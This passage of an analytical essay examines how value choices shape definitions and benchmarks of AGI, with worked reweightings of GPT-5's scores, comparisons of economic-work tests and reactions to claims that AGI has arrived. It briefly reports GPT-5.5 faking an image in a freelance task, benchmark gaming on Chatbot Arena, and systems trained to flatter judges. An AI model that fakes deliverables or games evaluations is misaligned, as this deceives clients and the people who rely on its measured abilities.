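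A critic could answer that the sentence withdraws only moral praise, and that calling the forger good at thinking is still an evaluation. This is right, but it is the same kind of evaluation as calling a chess move good. It grades a performance by a standard and doesn't imply that anyone should be glad of the result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call AGI a thick concept partly because its definitions include criteria for "what counts as good machine behavior". That phrase could mean behaviour that meets the test's standard or behaviour that we should want from machines. Every test with a pass mark, even a test of pumps, involves good behaviour in the first sense.

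If Väyrynen is right, a committee's definition could give "AGI" an entirely descriptive meaning, and calling a system an AGI would still sound like praise. The committee couldn't prevent this by rewriting the definition, because the praise would come from what its audience already thinks about intelligence. It could only disclaim the praise or use another name. Väyrynen's view is also compatible with Anderson's point about grouping, since values might explain why people grouped certain acts under one word even if the word doesn't mean that those acts are good.

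### Mixed claims

Researchers who use a thick concept soon want to know what causes the thing it refers to. This leads them to make what Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which are empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation where the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". "Systems that can remember past conversations are closer to AGI" would also be a mixed claim if values determined what the definition of AGI includes.

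She distinguishes this role for values from more familiar ones, such as helping to decide what to study or how much evidence to demand (the argument from inductive risk). A researcher's claims about well-being would still be mixed even if the researcher demanded the same evidence for every hypothesis.

A follower of Nagel would turn mixed claims into conditional ones. "Happiness can reduce well-being" would become "if well-being is good functioning over a whole life, happiness can reduce it." For AGI, an example is "if a Hendrycks score of 100 per cent is AGI, better long-term memory brings systems closer to AGI." People who disagree about values can all accept such statements.

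Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, because somebody still has to choose what goes after the "if". She adds that researchers still make value judgements after they have chosen a definition. Those who define well-being as authentic happiness must decide what is authentic, and economists who define it as getting what one prefers must decide which preferences count. Her main objection is that scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists came to think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. If scientists left all questions of value to philosophers, they would waste this knowledge.

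Peters answers that the philosophers would be doing their job badly if they ignored what the psychologists had learned. He also argues that value-laden definitions show science to be value-laden only if writing definitions is part of science, which depends on what we choose to call science. The reply about philosophers seems sound. The point about the word "science" doesn't help much with AGI, because the dispute there is about the definition itself, regardless of whether philosophers or scientists wrote it.

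AI testers might learn about values in the way Alexandrova describes. Suppose they find that a system correctly answers every question about other people's feelings but upsets half the people it talks to. They may realise that they never cared much about whether it could answer such questions. They would then have good reason to revise the definition, but the earlier results would still be correct under the old one.

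### A value-guided concept that anyone can measure

Alexandrova's objections leave open whether values must also affect the testing. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, argue that values need not. They distinguish a definition, which determines what a concept covers, from an indicator, which gives evidence that something falls under the concept. Their example is hypersegregation, a concept the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989 for American cities.

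Massey and Denton had compared 20 ways of measuring segregation and found that they fell into five groups. A minority may be unevenly spread, have little contact with the majority, occupy a small area, live near the city centre, or live in neighbourhoods that adjoin each other. Each of these has an index that runs from 0 to 1. The index for uneven spread is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{x_i}{X} - \frac{y_i}{Y}\right|$$

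Here $x_i$ is the number of minority residents in neighbourhood $i$ and $X$ is the number in the whole city, while $y_i$ and $Y$ are the same for white residents. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and one contains 80 per cent of the minority residents and 10 per cent of the white residents. The difference between the two groups' shares is 0.7 in each neighbourhood, so $D$ is 0.7, and 70 per cent of the minority residents would have to move for both neighbourhoods to have the same mix as the city.

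A minority is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on four of the five indices. Values helped determine these criteria. Massey and Denton presumably counted living near the city centre as a form of segregation because the centre had the oldest and worst housing, and they required several forms at once because they thought the harms made each other worse.

Values had no such role when Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the concept to the 2000 census. They found that black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would have got the same numbers. Risjord and colleagues also argue that values shouldn't influence the choice of index, because values that favour the most reliable index make no difference and values that favour a less reliable one do harm.

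This is a convincing example of a concept whose content reflects values but which can be applied without making value judgements. But it worked because all the evidence came from counting people. A test of artistic merit would need judges to evaluate the art using their own values, and removing those values to make the test more reliable would leave nothing to measure. The argument therefore applies directly to the Hendrycks score and to much of OpenAI's definition, but less well to wider values.

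People can report a panel's value judgements without making a value judgement themselves. A statistician who dislikes poetry can report that eight of the panel's ten judges preferred a system's poem. She can stay neutral because the judges have made the value judgement. Her report doesn't by itself show that the poem is good.

### Persuasive definitions

A definition can change people's attitudes even when its contents are clear. In a 1938 article, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep the strong feelings attached to it, in order to redirect what people care about. He imagined a community that calls people "cultured" if they are widely read and know the arts, and admires them for it. A critic then says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If he persuades the community, it will admire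 imaginative people instead. Stevenson noticed that words like "true" and "real" are often a sign of such a definition.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu provide a clear example. They want researchers to pay more attention to how a system works inside, and they call what they are looking for "True Intelligence". Unusually, they admit that the name is evaluative, describing it as "a flag planted in contested territory". But they insist that five conditions they set for it are not evaluative. One is whether a system has a shared way of representing what it sees and hears, and people's answers to that should not depend on whether they approve of it.

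They are right that the conditions can be applied neutrally. But they chose those conditions because they think research should move away from what they call mimicry, so their values shaped the definition's contents as well as the name. They do at least tell readers where the definition is meant to persuade.

"AGI" fits Stevenson's account less well. The term evokes strong feelings of hope and fear, and a company that defines it in terms of paid work may direct attention towards paid work. But a persuasive definition replaces an accepted meaning, and AGI never had one settled enough to replace. Someone who defines it for the first time in a contract may also not want to change anyone's attitudes. The account fits best when a writer says what AGI "really" is and expects the word to keep its prestige under that definition.

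A persuasive definition is not necessarily bad. It can be clear and can draw attention to something that deserves it. But people who would have wanted an argument for a new goal may accept the goal without one because it has an old name.

### Essentially contested concepts

If people keep redefining a word to suit their values, the dispute may never end. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that people who use them properly will inevitably and endlessly dispute how they should be used. His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

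Gallie required the concept to be a term of approval for some achievement. The achievement must have many parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be open to change in unpredictable ways. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added two conditions to rule out cases where people are simply confused and talking about different things. All sides must trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve on what that example achieved. Supporters of rival ideas of democracy, for instance, may all look back to the same revolutions.

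AGI meets most of the early conditions. It has many parts, new systems keep changing what people expect of it, and everyone knows that its definition is in dispute. It is only partly a term of approval, since some people use it for something they hope will never exist.

The original example is a harder fit. No AGI existed when the dispute began, so the obvious candidate is the human mind, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't use humans as its standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. It is also unclear whether rivalry between definitions improves anything, although it may have led to better tests. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether there is a shared example. He relies only on the prediction, suggested to him by the partial fit, that more evidence about what systems can do won't be enough to end the disagreement.

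That prediction is plausible for systems that meet some definitions and fail others, but less so for a system that meets nearly all of them. Rival ideas of democracy can require opposite things, such as more or less power for courts, but definitions of AGI mostly don't. A single system could do most paid work, match a well-educated adult and learn new skills efficiently. Many of the people who now disagree would then have little left to argue about, though those who think AGI requires a real mind could still disagree.

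### Neutrality and measurability come apart

The four senses in which a definition can be value-laden affect its neutrality and measurability differently. A value-laden motive threatens neither. Value-laden contents threaten neutrality, because a person who rejects the values has a reason to reject the definition. Two people who disagree about the contents can still get the same result when they apply them. Value-laden wording mainly affects how an audience interprets the definition. Measurability is at risk only when users have to make value judgements to apply the definition, and then only if competent users judge differently.

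A definition can be openly value-laden and fully measurable. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of their country's median. The choice of 60 reflects a view about how far behind the rest of society people can fall before it should concern a government, and no fact about incomes makes it the right number. Statisticians who think the line should be at 50 per cent, or who think relative poverty isn't poverty, can still agree from the same data on how many people are below 60 per cent. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova likewise thinks her own field can be value-laden, objective and empirical at once.

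The word "openly" matters because people can forget that they made a choice. A civil servant told Alexandrova about a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply "what evaluation means". Someone who has used OpenAI's definition long enough might come to feel the same way about economically valuable work.

Anderson argued in 2004 that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a conclusion decided in advance. A company that values translation may give it half the weight in a definition of AGI. But if the company picks the weights after seeing its own system's scores, so that the system is bound to pass, the result will be exact and reproducible but won't have tested anything.

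In the dispute over "Levels of AGI", Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treated the decision to include wider values and the resulting loss of measurability as parts of one problem. The decision concerns what the definition contains, and the loss comes from how it is applied. Morris and colleagues could have included comforting the bereaved because people value it, and then measured it by asking callers a month later how well they were sleeping. Their definition would have been no more neutral, but the testers would have had no value judgements to make. They would still have had to show that sleeping well is a good sign of having been comforted.

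## How far value choices change the verdict on a real system

A value judgement in a definition matters in practice only if it changes what people conclude about actual systems. We can check this for GPT-4 and GPT-5 because *A Definition of AGI* scores both models in each of its ten domains. The paper weights the domains equally, but readers can recalculate the totals with other weights. The scores date from 2025, so these calculations are only illustrations.

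### New weights for old scores

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for its three memory domains. Someone who wants a tutor for schoolchildren might count the first three domains double, which gives GPT-5 a score of 86 out of 130, or 66 per cent. Someone who wants an assistant that remembers its clients might double the memory domains instead, which gives 65 out of 130, or 50 per cent.

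A third person might add a new domain for social, artistic and moral ability and give it a fifth of the total weight. The ten old domains would then contribute 45.6 points to GPT-5's total, and the new one would add between 0 and 20. Until someone scores GPT-5 on the new domain, we know only that its total is between 45.6 and 65.6 per cent.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% |
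| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| The three memory domains count double | 25% | 50% |
| A new domain for wider values gets 20% | 21.6% to 41.6% | 45.6% to 65.6% |

GPT-5's total differs by 16 points between the tutor's weights and the assistant's, which is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on equal weights. Bolder choices change it more. If each domain can have between 5 and 20 per cent of the weight, GPT-5's total can be anywhere from 41 to 75.5 per cent. A headline that a model is "57 per cent of the way to AGI" therefore depends heavily on a choice of weights that few readers will know about.

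The ranking depends much less on value choices. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in seven domains and equally well in the other three, so it comes out ahead under any positive weights. People with different priorities can therefore agree that it is the better system.

Adding a domain could in theory put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5. If GPT-4 got full marks for wider values and GPT-5 got none, GPT-4 would lead once the new domain had more than about 23 per cent of the weight. Nobody expects such a result from these two models. But two rival systems from the same year may have similar totals and different strengths, in which case a small change in the weights could decide which comes first.

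### When the pass mark is 100 per cent

The weights affect which systems pass only if the pass mark is below 100 per cent. If it were 60, GPT-5 would fail with equal weights and pass with the tutor's. But Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI only if it scores 100, and a weighted average reaches 100 only if every domain in it does. With that pass mark, changing the weights can change how far a system is from AGI, but not whether it qualifies.

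A pass mark of 100 per cent also makes every task equally decisive. A system that did everything else perfectly but moved a mouse pointer slowly would score 99 per cent and fail, just as it would if it couldn't plan. Hardly anyone would refuse to call a system an AGI because it was slow with a mouse, so a committee would probably choose a lower pass mark, and its members would then have to argue about the weights.

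If the pass mark stays at 100, the value choices that can change the verdict are which domains to include, what earns full marks in each, and which humans set that standard.

Of these choices, the choice of which abilities to list can change the verdict most. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it would count as an AGI under a definition that covered only those abilities. Dropping only long-term memory storage from the list would raise its total to 63 per cent, which is still a clear failure.

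The standard for full marks is also a value choice, though one that is easier to overlook. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got all 3 points for writing, where the sample task is a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. But in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experienced writers judged professionals' short stories to be far better than those by models from 2023. These results can both be right, because writing a clear paragraph is much easier than writing a good story. Someone who wants AGI to include literary merit could therefore require a good story instead of a clear paragraph, without adding a new domain, and GPT-5 might lose up to 3 points.

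Changing which humans GPT-5 is compared with might affect the verdict less than one would expect. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were for memory, and most of the rest were for seeing, hearing and speed. Most adults, university-educated or not, can recall yesterday's conversation and tell whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". If the standard were the median adult instead of a well-educated one, GPT-5 would probably still fail most of what it fails now. An expert standard would be harder to meet, mainly in the subjects where GPT-5 now gets nearly full marks.

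### Penalising uneven profiles

An average lets a system make up for a weakness in one domain with a strength in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so that a system with no long-term memory should not get a respectable score because it is good at mathematics. The alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for unevenness:

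$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how much low scores pull the result down, with a lower $p$ penalizing them more. When $p$ is 1, the result is the ordinary average. At 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more.

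Suppose system A scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, while system B scores 45 in both.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 50 | 45 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 30 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 18 | 45 |
| Average over all $p$ from −1 to 1 | 31.5 | 45 |

The coherence-based measure in the last row puts B ahead of A, reversing the order given by the ordinary average. The rule for combining scores can therefore change a ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores and weights the domains equally.

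Fourati's coherence score can't reverse the order of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 is at least as good in every domain, but it lowers both totals sharply. Fourati gives GPT-5 58 per cent on the ordinary average (one point more than the published table), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean, with a coherence score of 24. GPT-4's coherence score is 7. The score doesn't change which systems pass at 100 per cent either, since a system reaches 100 on it only with full marks in every domain.

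The coherence score is very sensitive to GPT-5's zero for storing memories. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives a coherence score of about 23 on the published domain scores. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent instead, which no tester could reliably tell from zero, raises the score to about 36. If GPT-5 could store memories at 30 per cent of the human level, an improvement that Fourati simulates, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its coherence score would rise from about 23 to about 54.

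The measure also depends more than an average does on how finely the designers divide the domains. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, with a zero on a one-point task that required inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within the domain, that zero lowers the score from 70 per cent to 19 per cent. Most of this drop would disappear if the designers had treated the task as part of induction, where GPT-5 got half marks.

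Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about new puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is closer to those results than 58 is. This is weak evidence, because the designers of a puzzle test can lower its scores by choosing harder puzzles, so percentages from different tests can be close by accident.

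A better argument is that some abilities depend on others. If a system forgets its instructions after a day, its skill at mathematics may be of little use on a project that lasts a month. Testers could check this by giving it such a project. But a test like this could not show whether an uneven system is better than an even one, because that depends on who is asking. A mathematician looking for new proofs might reasonably prefer A, while a family looking for help with an elderly parent might prefer B.

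Fourati concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the coherence score. This is sensible because readers can see from a large difference between the two that the profile is uneven, though they still have to judge how much that should matter to them.

### Two measures of paid work

People who define AGI by economically valuable work have already chosen what to value, but they still face these problems. Two tests of such work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give very different results for the same model. OpenAI made GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, made the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two tests' designs in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

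| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts from 44 occupations | 240 real projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
| Typical result | a report, email or spreadsheet | a design, animation, 3D model or piece of music |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's |
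| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Highest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives GPT-5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index and the 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. Higher GDPval scores may exist by now. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the newer GPT-5.5 first on its own version of the test, but that version rates models against one another instead of against professionals, so its ratings don't measure how often a model matches human work.

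If the pass mark for AGI were half of all tasks, GPT-5.2 would pass easily on GDPval and fall far short on the Remote Labor Index. The designers of both tests wanted to measure valuable work and asked people to compare the AI's work with a professional's, so a disagreement about values can't explain much of the difference.

The kind of work seems to matter more than project length in explaining why models do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are good at, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes projects such as making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds or arranging a song for particular instruments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 fields of freelance work. Freelance projects take longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer ones, and perhaps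 slightly better.

Neither test covers the whole economy. The experts who wrote the GDPval tasks included all the information needed or made sure it was available online. A model has one attempt and cannot ask the client what he meant. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects for the other test because they are complete and self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect models that do better on both tests to be more useful in practice, but they think even a perfect score would not show that AI could do whole jobs unaided.

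Some of the remaining choices look technical but affect the verdict, such as whether a tie with a human counts. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2's work to a professional's on 50 per cent of tasks and called it a tie on another 21 per cent. The model therefore passes the "most" threshold on these tasks if ties count, but falls just short if it has to do better than the professional.

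As with whole jobs, choosing whether to measure automation by the number of projects or by money is a value judgement. The 240 freelance projects were worth about $144,000 in total, but Scale AI gives a median value of about $200, so the cheaper half was worth at most about $24,000. An AI agent that completed only that half would have automated 50 per cent of the projects but at most about 17 per cent of their value.

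The test conditions matter too. Early evaluations on the Remote Labor Index gave models an hour per project, and the environment lacked much of the software the projects required. By July 2026 the testers allowed 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional programs, and had a second AI agent criticise the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under eight months. Better models probably explain much of the rise, since GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored 6.3 and 15.8 per cent under similar conditions, but no one has published enough to say how much.

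The Remote Labor Index also complicates the contrast between economic and wider values. Many of its projects need artistic skill, and the judges decide whether a client would accept the result, so it measures a kind of artistic merit that people pay for. When the testers tried to replace the judges with an AI system, it ranked the models in nearly the same order but accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3 per cent for the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. So even a test of paid work can need slow and expensive human judgement, which people usually see as a problem with testing for wider values.

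### The claim in *Nature*

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their argument and objections from other philosophers.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that some cases are clear, since people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We judge other people by how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues think that some current systems qualify if we judge machines the same way, because those systems do many things as well as experts and we credit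 people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

This conflicts with the verdict of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the two groups may not disagree much about what AI systems can do. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 per cent, whereas the word "almost" in Chen and colleagues' standard allows some failures. The groups also treat missing abilities differently. Chen and colleagues accept that current systems do not form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. Will Conner, who commented on the article, replied that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison doesn't show otherwise. Chen and Conner agree that the systems lack this ability, so a better test of it would not resolve their disagreement.

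Memory raises the same question. Another commenter, David Duffy, compared the failings of language models to those of people with brain damage, such as patients who can't form new memories. He doesn't think such failings mean someone lacks general intelligence. This is a serious challenge to a test that one zero is enough to fail, since such a patient would fail it too. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their standard is a healthy, well-educated adult, and that the patient has lost part of the human range of abilities. That answer is consistent, but it means a person can have general intelligence in the ordinary sense without meeting their definition.

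Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be brilliant and still be unable to do some things a human mind does, such as controlling movement. Chen and colleagues could drop movement from their list of cognitive tasks, as Morris and colleagues did, but they would need a reason besides the list being too human.

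The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible message could hold a conversation without being intelligent. When a person talks sensibly, we know that a human brain produced the words and that our own brains work in a similar way. We don't have that evidence about a machine, so he thinks it is reasonable rather than biased to ask more of it. His objection barely affects a deflationary definition, which would only report how well a system did. It matters more for Chen and colleagues' claim that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", because that claim is about what the machines are.

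### GPT-6 Astra

Company leaders made simpler claims in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying that "AGI has arrived" and Greg Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." It notes that neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Brockman presented his claim as a personal view, but without a definition nobody can show that either man is wrong.

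The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed earlier. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test, 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. For Turing's game, the only evidence in the comparison comes from earlier GPT models. Another proposal comes from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list in his reply to Huang. One advantage of the list is that Marcus and Brundage chose the pass mark before Astra existed.

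OpenAI also announced a proof resolving a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more powerful internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped check it, so the AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the discovery. The distinction between the models might matter less under OpenAI's own definition, which several systems can arguably satisfy together. People could agree on which model did what and still disagree about whether to count the models together.

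Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that Chollet began, attracted the most attention. The test requires a system to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and reach it, with no instructions in words. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

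Astra's two scores differ because of the software that connected it to the test. One version treats every company's models alike and discards their reasoning after each request. The other keeps the reasoning that OpenAI's model has already done, so the model doesn't have to start again each time. The first version applies the same rule to every model, but it does the most harm to those that rely on their earlier reasoning.

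Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7 score, because both models should take the test under the same conditions. The 99.9 score is probably the better one for judging what Astra can do with its normal equipment. If the pass mark were 90 per cent, Astra would pass only with that equipment. The 37-point gap is more than twice the difference that the tutor's and the assistant's weights made to GPT-5's total, and people can switch from one score to the other without changing their minds about what is valuable.

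The same question arises for GPT-5's score, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't give full credit for workarounds such as stored records or a search engine. If they did, GPT-5 could gain up to 10 points for storing memories and 4 for accurate recall, raising its total from 57 to as much as 71 per cent.

According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, but cautioned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. The caution is reasonable, since the test deliberately leaves out language and social skill. The test can therefore show that a system lacks an important ability more easily than it can show that the system is an AGI.

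### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones asks how well each kind of definition would work for settling a public dispute. He rates each as high, partial or low on whether people can turn it into a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare a system with, and keeps a stable meaning over time. He then applies each kind of definition to a claim he wrote to represent a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks.

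| Kind of definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a set of tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | could be true |
| Does most paid work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | not enough evidence |
| "Levels of AGI" | partial | high | high | partial | partial | only "Emerging" |
| Matches a person's full range of abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial | false |
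| Learns new skills efficiently | high | high | partial | high | partial | false |

He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences he wants readers to see. His main finding is that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions the well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult as their standard, but they require a system to match her at everything, while the claim only requires it to beat her at many things. Given its scores, GPT-5 could fall short of their standard and still satisfy the claim.

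Aguilera Briones, the paper's only author, chose the definitions, sorted them into groups, rated them and wrote the claim, so the ratings are one person's opinion. He says that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings or applied the method to cases he did not choose. At least one rating is open to doubt. He rates definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues "high" for testability, where another rater might well put "partial". He gives the high rating because psychologists have a century of experience in designing the kind of tests these definitions use. But he also says this experience doesn't show that the tests measure the same thing in machines, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave much of the choice of tests to the grader.

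The verdicts in the last column also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on efficient learning relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a supporter of the efficient-learning definition might now reach a different verdict with the same definition and values.

### Telling the disagreements apart

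When two people disagree about whether Astra is an AGI, it helps to ask what would make them agree. If one thinks Astra would forget its instructions during a month-long project and the other doesn't, they disagree about a fact, and they could test it by giving Astra such a project. If one quotes 62.7 per cent and the other 99.9, they disagree about method, and they could probably settle it by saying what they want to use the score for. If both accept all the results but one wants AGI to include the ability to write good novels, they disagree about what AGI should include, and more testing won't settle that.

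Values can also influence disagreements about method. A company that prefers the set-up that gives its model a higher score may say that this set-up is more realistic. The company may be right, but it also has a product to sell. One way to check for bias is to ask whether it would defend the same set-up if a rival's model gained more from it.

Some disagreements are instead about what intelligence is and what counts as evidence of it. Maudlin and Chen, for example, could agree about every test result and about which abilities are worth having, and still disagree about whether good answers show that a machine is intelligent.

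In September 2026 Musser asked several researchers about AGI, and their answers show that people can easily seem to disagree about a system when they disagree about something else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that AGI arrived when models mastered language, because a model that can use language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On his view AGI came years before Astra, so no result from Astra could count against that view. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and said that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

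Agüera y Arcas could accept everything Goertzel said about Astra, because he separates how good a system is from how general it is. Goertzel's point about creativity is partly testable. A panel could compare Astra's research ideas with those of human scientists, without knowing which were which. If the panel preferred Astra's, Goertzel might change his mind about the system, or he might reply that the judges had rewarded polish and missed what makes an idea original. In that case, he and the panel would have to discuss what they value in an idea before another test could help.

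## What a published measure does, and who may set it

If a panel rated AI systems' research ideas every year and published the results, companies would soon build systems to please the panel, even if its members didn't want to influence anyone. This gives critics of neutral definitions an argument that doesn't depend on what a definition contains. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite social scientists who hold that merely having a shared standard favours some people and some values, which would make it important who sets the standard.

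### How a common scale changes what it measures

Commensuration means putting different qualities on a common scale. Prices do this for haircuts and rice, and the Hendrycks score does it for mathematics and memory. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens gave a well-known account of it in 1998. A common scale lets people compare things they know little about, which especially helps large institutions coordinate their actions and make decisions automatically.

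Less powerful groups sometimes resist by insisting that something cannot be measured. In the 1970s the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell, Arizona, refused to sell land that a planned dam would have flooded. Officials needed a dollar value for the land to weigh the dam's costs against its benefits, but any amount implied that enough money could replace it. The government dropped the plan in 1981. This kind of objection applies more to a total score for AGI than to a profile, which keeps the abilities separate.

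Espeland and Stevens also argued that once people organise their work around a scale, it becomes "more constitutive of what it measures". Espeland and Michael Sauder later documented this in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks by a formula. Because the formula counted applicants' test scores, schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants who scored well. Some schools put weaker applicants into part-time courses, where their scores didn't count. The formula also included a survey of each school's reputation. Few respondents know most of the schools they rate, so they may rely on last year's ranking, which then helps to produce the reputation scores used in the next one.

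The magazine's formula counted scores and ignored need, and schools responded by favoring high scorers over poor students for scholarships. Nobody at the magazine had to believe that high scorers deserved the money more. The same could happen if a committee left tact out of its definition of AGI only because it had no good test for it. A company whose investors watched the score would have little reason to assign engineers to work on tact, just as if the committee had judged tact worthless.

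This is a good reason to think that a neutral-looking standard can favour some values, especially whatever is easy to measure. But it applies only if people can and do pursue the score. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's formula, so no company can organise its research around raising that score.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can also stop working because people pursue it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the idea to almost any target, usually in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the share of a law school's graduates who had jobs was a fair sign of employer demand for them until some schools began hiring their own graduates.

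Goodhart's law has exceptions. A weightlifter who trains only for the lifts in a competition still gets better at lifting. A measure becomes less reliable when there is an easier way to raise the score than improving at the thing it measures, and bigger rewards give people more reason to look for one.

Meta found such a way in April 2025. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised the score of an experimental version that ranked second on the site's leaderboard. Meta had adapted that version for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The public, downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

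*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the release. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but private testing could raise a company's published score through chance alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best score will be about 20 points too high. A company that publishes only that score will usually beat an equally good rival that tested one version.

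Chatbot Arena relies on human judgement, so this case matters for anyone who hopes to measure wider values with panels of judges. Judges who can recognise good writing may still be influenced by flattery, and a company can train a system to flatter them.

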